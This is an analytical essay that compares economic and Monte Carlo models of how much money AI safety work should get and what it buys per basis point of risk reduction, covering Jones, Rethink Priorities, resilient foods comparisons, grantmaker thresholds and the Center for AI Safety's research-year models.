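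The range for ξ, from 0 to 0.99, leaves out scenarios in which reducing risk has a low dollar cost. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so at the baseline value, removing half of the removable risk costs $31 trillion (about $900 billion per basis point near the start of the curve). At the most optimistic value, 0.99, removing half still costs $4.7 trillion. Dickens thinks $1 trillion would be enough to solve alignment completely, and his entire distribution falls outside the range for ξ.

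The case for spending would be strong if alignment were cheap, even with the units corrected and the risk at 1%. If $100 billion were enough to remove half of the removable risk, the best budget would be about $70 billion a year for ten years. That is only 0.2% of GDP, but 70 times what Jones guesses companies spend now.

Jones often uses a similar figure in talks, saying that spending $100 billion a year, or a third of one percent of GDP, would be easy to justify on selfish grounds alone. His baseline doesn't support spending that much. Over ten years, the spending would total $1 trillion and remove 2.2% of the removable risk, or 1.1 basis points. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, that reduction is worth about $380 billion. With a 5% risk, it would be worth $1.9 trillion, which is more than it cost.

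A smaller problem is that expert forecasts of AI risk are probably too low to use as δ0, the risk if nobody does any safety work. Experts presumably take into account the safety work they expect people to do.

### Risk reduction per dollar

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) presents Jones's paper as evidence that the field is thousands of times too small ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). In response, a reader asked how much risk reduction each dollar was assumed to buy. The reader had seen only a summary of the paper, which does specify this through φ and ξ, but the objection is still a good one because the values of φ and ξ are assumed.

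Jones's best reply is his robustness results. In the published version, cutting either φ or ξ to 0.2 still leaves optimal spending above 5% of GDP, and spending is at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on his exact baseline, but the true values could still lie outside his ranges. He acknowledges that making either parameter five times smaller would bring spending to zero. Once the units are corrected, the reply works only if the model assumes a higher risk or gives more weight to future people.

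The same reader worried that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, since many people who work on AI risk already accuse each other of making it worse. Neither Jones's formula nor Cotton-Barratt's model allows for this possibility. A society that thought a large budget might do harm would want to start with a smaller one and see what happened, but Jones's model can't represent this because it has only one period and one decision.

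Another commenter pointed out that GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the value Jones places on a life. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who compare a programme's cost with the value the government usually places on a life, not with the best charity in the world. That seems right, so a budget that passes Jones's test could still be a poor use of a donor's money.

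Jones's formula has only one kind of spending, but a country could try to reduce AI risk by funding safety research or by slowing AI progress. After a conference on the economics of transformative AI where Jones's paper was a central topic, Gans wrote in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence was to slow AI progress dramatically. If so, most of the cost would be the lost benefit of AI rather than research budgets, and ξ would have to measure how much risk a given loss of output removes. Jones himself suggests a heavy tax on AI chips, which would both slow progress and pay for safety research.

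In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) finds its central conclusion hard to dispute but doubts that governments value avoiding extinction the way Jones does. She compares AI with asteroids, where the technology for reducing the risk is better and more clearly defined. She estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion to reduce the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000, or about $0.75 million per life. This is a tenth of the figure in Jones's model. At that value, optimal spending would be zero even in the published version of his model.

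Government spending on asteroids is evidence of what governments do, and they may be spending too little. Chevalier also expects countries to rely on one another to pay for alignment research, since research funded by one country protects the others for free. This free-riding doesn't arise in Jones's model because a single decision-maker sets the budget.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner who faces a 1% risk would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid it. Their calculation leaves out the effectiveness of spending, because it compares a world with risky AI to one where the spending makes a good outcome certain. It therefore gives the most a society should pay for complete safety. How much a society should actually spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which φ and ξ are meant to capture.

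*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Jones but replaces his single risk at the end of a period with a danger that builds up over about 18 months of rapid AI progress. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers all later danger, so early work protects more than late work. In the baseline scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The effectiveness of the research is again an assumption, and extra computing power helps relatively little if much of the progress in safety would happen without it.

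## Monte Carlo models that compare AI safety with other causes

Michael Dickens also helped write Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, which compares AI safety with global health and animal welfare. The model converts every benefit into disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted and reports how many a project averts per $1,000. One DALY is the loss of a year of healthy life.

### One run of the model

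For a project on existential risk, the user enters distributions for its cost and for the proportion by which it would cut the yearly risk. The user also enters the chance that the project has any effect and the chance that the effect is harmful.

Each run randomly draws the project's cost, its effect size, and whether it works, does nothing or backfires. The run also determines whether a catastrophe happens over the next few decades, with and without the project. In most runs the project doesn't change whether a catastrophe happens, so it has a cost but no benefit. In a few runs it prevents or causes a catastrophe, and the model counts the years of human life gained or lost. By default the model stops counting after 1,000 years and assumes everyone stays on Earth, but users can extend the future to include the settlement of other star systems.

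### The default AI projects

The tool comes with two template projects on AI misalignment, one small and one very large. Users who tried it recorded these defaults for the large one, which the tool calls a megaproject:

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Cost | $8 billion to $28 billion |
| Chance of having any effect | 2.7% |
| Chance that an effect is good | 70% |
| Size of a bad effect, relative to a good one | 30% |
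| Cut in existential risk if the project works | 0.001 to 0.05 |

The last row is partly a guess. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post quoted that range without naming the project, but the range reproduces the megaproject's results well if we read it as a cut of 0.1 to 5 percentage points. The small project's range is 0.000001 to 0.000055.

We can work out the megaproject's average effect without any simulation. If the range is a 90% interval of a log-normal distribution, the average cut is 1.43 percentage points. Then:

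expected cut in risk = 0.027 × 1.43 × (0.70 − 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.024 percentage points

That is 2.4 basis points. If 10 billion people live on Earth for the next 1,000 years, preventing extinction saves 10 trillion years of life. The project costs $15 billion, so it averts about 157 DALYs per $1,000. The tool's own output was 154.

Now suppose the user thinks alignment is much harder and makes the effect ten times smaller.

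| Result | Defaults | Effect ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cut in risk, in basis points | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| Cost per basis point | $6.4 billion | $64 billion |
| DALYs averted per $1,000 | 157 | 16 |
| Runs in which the project prevents extinction, out of 150,000 | 41 | 4 |
| Runs in which it causes extinction, out of 150,000 | 5 | 0.5 |

In the tool, GiveWell's standard for funding a charity is 21 DALYs per $1,000. The megaproject is well above that standard with the defaults and slightly below it with the smaller effect, so a belief about the difficulty of alignment can reverse the ranking. Chicken welfare campaigns, at about 719 DALYs per $1,000, are more cost-effective than the megaproject in both cases.

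Another commenter multiplied the inputs and got a 0.6% reduction in existential risk over the century. That figure is consistent with the tool's output only if it means 0.6% of the existing risk. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points would avert about 4,000 DALYs per $1,000.

### Where a belief about difficulty can go

No input represents D, the required effort. Someone who thinks alignment is hard can enter either a smaller effect or a larger chance of failure, and the choice makes almost no difference to the results. Each run ends either with extinction or without it, so cutting the chance of any effect from 2.7% to 0.27% produces the same table as cutting the size of the effect tenfold.

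Cost and effect are also separate inputs. If a user raises the budget from $15 billion to $150 billion, the chance of success doesn't change unless the user edits it too, which makes mistakes easy. One commenter noticed that the templates made the megaproject more likely to fail than the small project, with the same chance of backfiring if it did fail. That can't happen in a threshold model, because a larger budget covers every value of D that a smaller one covers. A member of the Rethink Priorities team agreed and expected to update the templates.

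The team had something like a threshold in mind. When a commenter objected that $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success, a team member replied that alignment may be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that the money probably isn't needed. The team member added that even between those extremes, someone still has to persuade developers to adopt the solution.

In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the user should enter the probability that D lies between what others will spend and that amount plus the project's budget, multiplied by the chance of adoption. But the tool doesn't help users calculate this. A user who thinks alignment is nearly solved and another who thinks it is hopeless could both enter 1% and get the same result, although they would disagree about the remaining risk and the value of a project ten times as large.

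### How backfiring affects the average

With the default values, the possibility of backfiring lowers the expected benefit by only about 13%, because bad effects are rarer and smaller than good ones. The expected benefit would be negative if fewer than 23% of effects were good, or if a bad effect were more than 2.3 times as large as a good one.

It matters more to a funder who dislikes risk. The tool can also score projects with weightings that count harm more heavily than benefit or discount unlikely successes. Across these weightings, the megaproject's score ranged from −56 to 154.

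Backfiring could also matter more if it is correlated with other inputs. Rethink Priorities points out that the expected value of the work could become massively negative if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would settle space quickly. The model can't represent this correlation because it draws each input independently. In the example above, the project prevents extinction about eight times as often as it causes it, so the benefit would disappear if the futures lost were worth about eight times as much, on average, as the futures saved. That difference is small compared with the range of values the model allows for the future.

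### Space settlement and averages that change sign

When users extend the future beyond 1,000 years, two inputs matter far more than the rest: the time until humanity's successors go extinct and the speed at which they settle space. The model assumes that settlement spreads at a constant speed in every direction, so the settled volume grows with the cube of speed times time. Adding up the population over the whole period gives:

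total years of life ∝ speed³ × time⁴

Doubling the speed of settlement therefore multiplies the value of survival by 8, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16, while doubling the value of each life only doubles it. The result is also proportional to the effect of AI safety work, so making settlement 2.2 times as fast offsets a tenfold reduction in that effect. A belief about the difficulty of alignment that could reverse the ranking over 1,000 years is unlikely to reverse it over a million.

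The long future also makes the averages unstable. Rethink Priorities found that the averages switched between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and stabilized only after billions of runs. A team member explained that a 1% difference in the rate of expansion makes a huge difference over 50,000 years, so the most extreme run can determine whether the average is positive or negative. If a quarter of the runs that matter are harmful, about a quarter of the sets will have a negative average. By the same reasoning, the megaproject's defaults would give a negative average in about one set in nine.

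Even if the small project never failed or backfired, it would prevent extinction in still fewer runs, only about two out of 150,000. A negative average from one set of runs mostly reflects how few runs contribute anything to it, so it is very weak evidence that a project does harm.

### Is simulation necessary?

One commenter asked why the model needed simulation, since cost-effectiveness is essentially a product of a few uncertain quantities and its distribution could be calculated directly. The Rethink Priorities team answered that simulation is more flexible and that some parts of the model, such as risks that change from one era to the next, would be hard to calculate directly. Dickens had raised the same question while working on the model, but the team didn't have the capacity to build a direct calculation. He later wrote much of the code for one in his spare time and found exact simplifications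 easy but general numerical methods much harder.

Another commenter suggested splitting the model in two. One part would calculate the chance that the project changes the outcome, as in the worked example above, and the other would use all 150,000 runs to estimate the value of avoiding extinction. This would solve most of the sampling problem, because none would be wasted on runs in which the project changes nothing, but it wouldn't improve the inputs.

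The tool also makes causes harder to compare because it draws new values for each project, even for assumptions that several projects share, such as the background level of risk. Comparing two projects using the same values for these assumptions in each run would often show more clearly which is better.

Rethink Priorities also warns that the model can't account for uncertainty about its own structure, so leaving out an important parameter makes the spread of results too narrow. The model covers extinction and smaller catastrophes. It leaves out outcomes that are as bad as extinction but don't kill everyone, which matters particularly for AI because a permanent loss of control to AI systems is one such outcome. The model also assumes that a project has no lasting effect on risk, though a commenter argued that an aligned superintelligence could lower risk permanently.

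The team told users to put "very little trust" in the default projects. It had planned to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but struggled to agree on the values. One critic replied that many users would adopt the defaults anyway, which the team accepted as fair. The figure of 154 DALYs per $1,000 is therefore useful for seeing how the model behaves, but should not be treated as an estimate of what AI safety work achieves.

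### The 2026 successor

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between causes, along with a new model for deciding the split. The model rates existing grantmaking funds instead of individual projects. It estimates how much good each fund does with its next dollar and how quickly that declines as the fund receives more. It then allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, each going to whichever funds look best at that point.

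The declining returns improve on the 2023 model, which gave only one point on the success curve. But they come from internal assessments, outside experts and fund managers rather than from a distribution for D, and they mostly reflect the idea that a fund makes its best grants first. Because every fund's returns fall as it grows, the model also can't represent the early part of an S-shaped curve.

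Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists, among the model's uncertain assumptions, how much particular projects can reduce extinction risk. It also states that the model doesn't distinguish between a project that becomes less likely to succeed as it grows and one that becomes more likely to backfire. A risk-averse funder would treat the two very differently.

The model combines 14 worldviews, which differ on matters such as risk and the weight of future generations. The effect of alignment difficulty depends on the worldview. In one worked example, Rethink Priorities gives funds that reduce existential risk a score of around 10^31, even after discounting effects beyond 500 years by 90%, and gives GiveWell about 20,000. Making alignment ten or even a million times harder would not change that comparison for a risk-neutral donor. Greater difficulty could still move money from AI to other existential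 risks, and in the example the first $10 million goes to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund. Five worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, ignore everything after the first 100 years, and in these difficulty matters more for comparisons with global health.

The model also cuts the estimated value of work outside AI by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI makes that work obsolete. A staff member chose this figure after informally asking several people. Raising it to 90% moves surprisingly little money to AI safety, because the split between causes also depends on attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the method of combining worldviews.

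### Resilient foods against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares spending about $100 million on planning and research for resilient foods with further spending on AI safety. Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years.

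The AI half of the model comes from the Oxford Prioritisation Project and uses the same question about doubling as Cotton-Barratt and Dewey's career calculator.

| Input | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers by the time risky AI arrives | 90 to 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of bad scenarios averted by doubling the work | 0.1% to 10% | 3% |
| Researchers eventually added by each one who joins now | 0.75 to 5 | 2.3 |
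| Cost of a researcher's whole career | $3 million to $10 million | $6 million |

Two methods of estimating the existential risk from AI give a weighted average of about 5.4%. Multiplying the averages, and including the calculator's factor of 1.4 for logarithmic returns, gives:

risk reduction per dollar = (0.054 × 0.03 × 1.4 × 2.3) / (500 × $6 million) = about 1.7 in a trillion

That makes a basis point cost just under $60 million. The denominator is $3 billion, the level of AI safety spending at which Denkenberger and colleagues also make the comparison. The factor of 1.4 is higher than in the Oxford project's original model, so that model probably didn't assume logarithmic returns.

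The doubling question represents the difficulty of alignment as the share of the risk that each doubling would remove. In the box version of Cotton-Barratt's model, removing all the risk would take 33 doublings at the average answer of 3%, and 100 at the median of 1%. The average is higher than the median because it depends heavily on the more optimistic draws.

The resilient foods half has two versions, one using Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other using Sandberg's inputs. The table shows how many times as cost-effective resilient foods are, on average, as AI safety, with the probability that they are more cost-effective in brackets.

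| Spending on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) |

Sandberg's version has lower ratios but higher probabilities because its inputs are less spread out. An earlier paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (2021), found a weaker advantage over AI safety, with a 50% to 88% probability that planning for such a loss is more cost-effective.

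### What the food comparison depends on

Logarithmic returns matter much more for food than for AI. On the AI side, they multiply the result by only 1.4. But spending on resilient foods had been below $1 million, and under logarithmic returns the next dollar after the first million is worth about 21 times the average dollar in a programme that reaches $100 million, which explains the jump from 20 to 400. If returns were constant for both, each dollar for resilient foods would be about 29 times as good as a dollar for AI safety in the survey version and 14 times as good in Sandberg's.

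Dropping the assumption therefore shrinks the advantage of resilient foods for the next dollar but doesn't reverse it. A more optimistic view of alignment couldn't reverse it alone either, because in Sandberg's version, doubling the work on AI safety would have to avert 300% of the bad scenarios to match resilient foods, which is impossible. At the 100 millionth dollar, averting 12% would be enough in Sandberg's version and 18% in the survey version. These figures are just above the top of the 90% interval, so the difficulty of alignment could determine where the last dollars should go.

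Denkenberger and colleagues call their result robust because reversing it for the next dollar spent takes unfavourable values for three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. However, they changed only the inputs for resilient foods, on the grounds that the Oxford project had already considered the uncertainties in the AI half. One input in the AI half, the number of researchers, looks wrong because a normal distribution with the stated interval gives about a 2% chance of a negative number, unless the model cuts it off at zero. Dividing by values close to zero can make the average for AI safety almost arbitrary, so the probabilities in the table are more reliable than the ratios.

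The food inputs are also somewhat doubtful. Only eight of the 32 researchers surveyed answered, including two of the paper's authors and other affiliates of ALLFED, an organisation that works on resilient foods. The paper acknowledges that this could bias the results in favour of these foods. It also treats both AI safety work and resilient food work as beneficial on balance, so unlike the Rethink Priorities model, it has no runs in which AI safety work causes a catastrophe.

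The case for resilient foods is also weaker if AGI arrives sooner. The survey version assumes that preparations stay useful for an average of 20 years, and Sandberg's assumes about 75. The paper notes that AGI would cut this period short, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology for surviving a food crisis. If AGI arrives in five years and the benefits are spread evenly over time, the next dollar spent on resilient foods goes from 400 times as good as one spent on AI safety to 100 times in the survey version, and from 100 times to about 7 in Sandberg's. Averaged over the whole programme, resilient foods would still be five times as good as AI safety in the survey version, but only about two thirds as good in Sandberg's.

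## Back-of-envelope estimates that assume a price for risk reduction

The simplest estimates assume that a certain sum of money lowers the risk of catastrophe by a certain amount, and the rest is multiplication. They have no success curve, so any belief about how hard alignment is has to go into the assumed price, which is usually the input with the least evidence behind it. Published prices range from a few million dollars to $100 billion per basis point of risk reduction, partly because people mean different things by "price".

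### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, consider a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They use official values of a life, as Jones does, but no curve. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A global catastrophe here kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so each American's risk of dying falls by at least 0.055 points. Then:

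330 million Americans × 0.055% = 181,500 lives

181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The $7 million figure is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life, and 7% is the highest discount rate in the official guidance. Even with these assumptions, the benefit is 1.6 times the cost. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, and the calculation uses $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

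Shulman and Thornley don't derive their estimate that the package would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and say that they don't have space for a full defence. Their conclusion leaves some room for error, because the package would break even with a cut of 0.062 percentage points on their cautious inputs, or 0.025 with the higher value of a life and the lower discount rate.

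Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, $300 billion goes to pandemics and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate separately what the $10 billion achieves, so their argument could succeed even if alignment were impossible, provided the other measures reduced risk by the whole 0.1 percentage points. To pass the same cost-benefit test alone, the AI spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. They take from Ord a 10% risk from AI over the century, or about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove roughly one seven-hundredth of the risk per decade.

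### A billion dollars for one percent of the risk

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis asked whether preventing extinction is worthwhile for someone who gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. He counted only the 7.6 billion people then alive, who had 32.5 years left on average, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly over the years, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes one percent of that risk. He took the size of this reduction from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biological risks, so it isn't an estimate about AI.

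His simulation gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, ranging from $1,500 to $26,000. The best global health charities spend less than that per year of life, but rich countries' healthcare systems pay more.

The $9,200 figure is probably too high as a guide for funders. Lewis also reports that $1 billion saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation, which is about $3,000 per year of life. He probably got the higher figure by averaging the cost per year across all the draws, and draws in which the project achieves almost nothing have huge costs per year. For a funder who wants to save as many years as possible, the average number of years saved per dollar is a better guide.

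The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill make a similar assumption about AI in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, which they consider highly conservative, and estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would reduce that chance by at least 1% of its value, or 0.001 percentage points. On their main estimate of 10^24 future lives, $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives. If alignment work were a million times less effective, $100 would still do as much good as saving a million lives. Difficulty matters more on their most restrictive estimate of 100 trillion future lives, where $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. Alignment work would then have to be 5,000 times less effective to do only as much good per dollar as a charity that saves a life for $5,000.

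In the comments on Lewis's post, one reader started from a 10% risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years and supposed that an extra $1 billion of safety research would remove 1% of that risk. Under those assumptions, saving the life of someone alive today costs $125, though the reader said they were probably less optimistic. Another commenter described a Centre for Effective Altruism model in which 10,000 researchers lower existential risk from 7% to 6% in ten years, for £5 billion. This commenter had worked on the model and said the team made up the figure because it sounded reasonable. They now thought the resulting cost per year of life should be 10 to 100 times higher.

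| Estimate | Assumed risk | Price per basis point | Cost of removing the whole risk at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 1% this century | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley | 1.85% this decade | $40 billion | $7.4 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.1% this century | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| First commenter | 10% in 50 years | $100 million | $100 billion |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 7% by 2050 | £50 million | £35 billion |

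Greaves and MacAskill's price per basis point is a hundred times the first commenter's only because they assume a smaller AI risk to begin with. Both estimates assume that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, so we can't infer a view about difficulty from a price per basis point unless we also know the starting risk. Lewis's price is higher still, partly because his project needs $1 billion every year for a century, while the commenter's needs it once.

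### What grantmakers say they will pay

These are all guesses about what money can achieve. Grantmakers also need to know the most they should pay for a basis point of risk reduction. Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* warns against setting that limit at what a basis point is worth. Sempere once valued a good pair of headphones at $6,000 or more, for their effect on mental health and productivity, but could buy excellent ones for under $500. Similarly, a funder with a limited budget should pay as little as possible for each basis point, however valuable it is.

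The largest public collection of prices for risk reduction is the discussion under *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a question on the Effective Altruism Forum about how much the movement should pay to reduce existential risk from any source by 0.01 percentage points.

| Price per basis point | How the respondent reached it |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved, divided by 10,000 |
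| $3.5 billion | 7 billion people alive, at $5,000 per life |
| $1 billion | Gut estimate |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Working back from a project that funders had come round to supporting |
| $154 million | Guesses at how the risk would change if the movement lost some of its money |
| $34 million to $340 million | Working back from a claim that one fund's grants are 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants |
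| $25 million to $50 million | The sum the respondent would be reluctant to trade for a basis point in either direction |

The $20 billion figure came from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field. It was an estimate for research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Cotra presented it as conservative and said AI work looked more cost-effective. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend all its money on reducing existential risk without running out of good projects. *What does good look like for longtermism* describes a rule that used the answer, under which Open Philanthropy makes a grant this year only if it is more cost-effective than whatever its last dollar will eventually buy. At $20 billion per basis point, saving a present life costs $25,000, about five times what the Against Malaria Foundation needs to save one, so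 spending at that price makes sense only for a funder who also values future generations.

Linchuan Zhang, who asked the question, gave the range of $100 million to $1 billion as a decision rule. Zhang would comfortably fund a project at $100 million per basis point if the estimate was robust, and at $300 million if the project was also urgent. Zhang leaned against funding at $1 billion but favoured more research, and opposed funding at well above $10 billion. In September 2022 Zhang added that the figures were off-the-cuff and probably too low, and worried that people would base large decisions on them and then cite one another. This had already begun, since Sempere mentions an unpublished set of valuations derived from Zhang's prices.

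Collections of estimates can also spread mistakes. Sempere's review describes Rethink Priorities' default AI project as cutting risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the cut is 0.6 percentage points, the price is $130 million to $330 million per basis point. The output of Rethink Priorities' own tool implies $6.4 billion per basis point.

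Sempere published the review in July 2026 but wrote it several years earlier. It proposes three thresholds:

- **$5.4 million:** the price at which funders could remove all existential risk with the money they have. Sempere would fund anything cheaper enthusiastically.
- **$27 million:** the median cost of a basis point through technical AI safety research, from a guess that the whole community has cut the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points.
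- **About $3 billion:** the price if 10 to 100 million people worked for 5 to 50 years to avert an otherwise certain catastrophe. Sempere would reject anything more expensive.

The averaging problem in Lewis's estimate is worst at the middle threshold. There, the mean price is $94 billion per basis point, but averaging the risk reduction per dollar in the same simulation gives a price of $7.4 million.

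More recent statements contain fewer numbers. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), mentions grants "clearly above our bar" without specifying the bar. It also says that staff time is the main limit on the team's impact, which a price in dollars doesn't capture. In the comments on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell*, from September 2025, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff listed philosophical disagreements that make it hard to compare AI safety work with GiveWell's charities. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the most anyone could sensibly offer was an estimate of what an extra million dollars does under stated assumptions.

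### Dividing the field's impact by its size

Jordan Taylor's career estimate took a similar shortcut with people instead of dollars, until a commenter objected to its use of the average return per researcher. Dividing Taylor's 10% chance of averting disaster among 1,000 researchers gives an average of 100 in a million each.

Taylor's correction assumes that contributions shrink exponentially as researchers join. If P is the chance of success with the whole field and h is the chance with half of it, and the decline starts with the first researcher, then:

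marginal return / average return = −2 × ln(q) × q² / (1 − q²), where q = P/h − 1

| Chance of success with half the field, if the whole field has 10% | Marginal return as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 6% | 65% |
| 7% | 38% |
| 8% | 18% |
| 9% | 5% |

The correction ranges from nothing to a factor of about 20, depending on a question nobody has much evidence about.

The commenter who raised the objection expected the result to fall only a little if another doubling of effort would remove 5–10% of the risk. That seems right, because with 1,000 researchers, such a doubling makes one more researcher worth roughly 70 to 150 in a million, compared with the average of 100. Another commenter thought the objection nitpicky and pointed out that it could instead raise the result. The field was still smaller than Taylor had assumed for later years, so if returns diminish, someone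 joining early would contribute more than the eventual average.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* shows how large the gap can be. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so a basis point is 100 microdooms. The post estimates the effect of a career in three ways. The last column converts each estimate into a price, using the $6 million average cost of a career from Denkenberger and colleagues' comparison with resilient foods.

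| Assumption | Microdooms averted per career | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| The present 350 people together cut the risk by 10 points | 286 | $2.1 million |
| Returns are logarithmic, and 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points | 49 | $12 million |
| Growing from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points, each contributing equally | 10 | $60 million |

The first two rows are nearly the same estimate. On the logarithmic curve behind the 49, the first 350 people cut the risk by about 10 percentage points, so 286 is the average return per person at that point and 49 is the marginal return. The ratio between them is the natural logarithm of 350, or 5.9. The marginal figure goes out of date quickly as the field grows. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* puts the field at about 1,100 people, and at that size the same curve gives 16 microdooms per extra career.

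The mean of 286 microdooms is also far above what a typical researcher averts. If a tenth of the researchers account for 90% of the impact, as the post assumes, the median researcher averts only 31. Taylor answered this kind of worry by saying that newcomers who can't tell where they will fall should use the mean, and revise it once they have some evidence about their own ability.

### What a constant price implies about difficulty

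Applying the same price to any amount of spending assumes that the success curve is a straight line, so the first dollar does as much good as the last. In a threshold model, this means that D is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the cost of removing the whole risk. Few people in these discussions seem to believe this. Zhang agreed with a reader's suggestion that Zhang's figures applied only at current margins, because billions of dollars would use up the best opportunities.

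The respondent who arrived at $154 million gave enough numbers to show how far a constant price can mislead. They supposed that the movement had $50 billion and guessed what the existential risk over the next 100 years would be if it lost various amounts. Read from the bottom of the budget upwards, the guesses form a curve:

| Total money | Remaining risk | Price per basis point since the previous row |
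|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | – |
| $30 billion | 12% | $60 million |
| $40 billion | 10.8% | $83 million |
| $45 billion | 10.35% | $111 million |
| $48 billion | 10.13% | $136 million |
| $50 billion | 10% | $154 million |

The average price over the whole $50 billion is $71 million, less than half the final price. The trend in the table suggests that removing all the remaining risk, if money could do it at all, would cost far more than the additional $154 billion implied by holding the final price constant.

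A small funder can reasonably ignore most of the change in price as spending grows. Under logarithmic returns, treating the price as constant overstates the benefit by only 0.5% for a donor who adds 1% to total spending. The overstatement is 44% for a funder who doubles the total, and a factor of nearly four for one who raises it tenfold. Someone giving $1 million to a field that receives $1 billion a year needs only the price at the current margin, and estimates of that price could easily be wrong by a factor of ten for other reasons.

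Large funders can't rely on this defence. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, so its own grants may change the price. A local figure also needs updating when other people's plans change. Sempere notes that a new billionaire could fund all the plausible technical research, which would make the AI safety threshold useless. But returns depend on total spending by the time advanced AI arrives, so a donor who in 2021 already expected the recent growth in spending has no reason to raise the price now.

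A large funder can instead use a price as a cut-off, as Open Philanthropy's last-dollar rule does, funding every opportunity below that price and saving the rest of its money. Risk reduction gets more expensive as spending grows, but this doesn't matter because the funder stops at the cut-off. But to choose the cut-off, the funder has to predict what its last dollar will buy, which requires at least a rough success curve.

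## The Center for AI Safety's models of training programmes

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 models rate training programmes by how much useful research they add per dollar. They do not estimate the cost of reducing AI risk by a basis point (0.01 percentage points), which a funder choosing between two programmes may not need to know.

The models measure research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a research scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time counts as a tenth of an hour. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model, counts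 ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and research on some topics counts for nothing.

### From participants to research years

The model adds up each participant's research over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = researcher type × ability × sum over 60 years of (time spent × relevance × productivity × chance of still working in AI × time discount)

The model does this once with the programme and once without it, and multiplies the difference by the number of participants. Someone who would have done the same safety research anyway therefore adds nothing to the total. For students, the researcher type is an average over possible careers, weighted by their chances of getting into a top PhD programme and then finding a research job.

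The modellers start with a simple example in which $200,000 pays for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and the programme leads those who do to spend 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant:

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million

That calculation has no time discount, but the full model discounts research by 20% per year. A year of research done eight years from now, when a student now entering their third year might finish a PhD, is therefore worth about a sixth of a year of research today. A lifetime of steady research is worth about 4.5 years of present work if it starts now, and about 0.75 years if it starts in eight years.

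### Results

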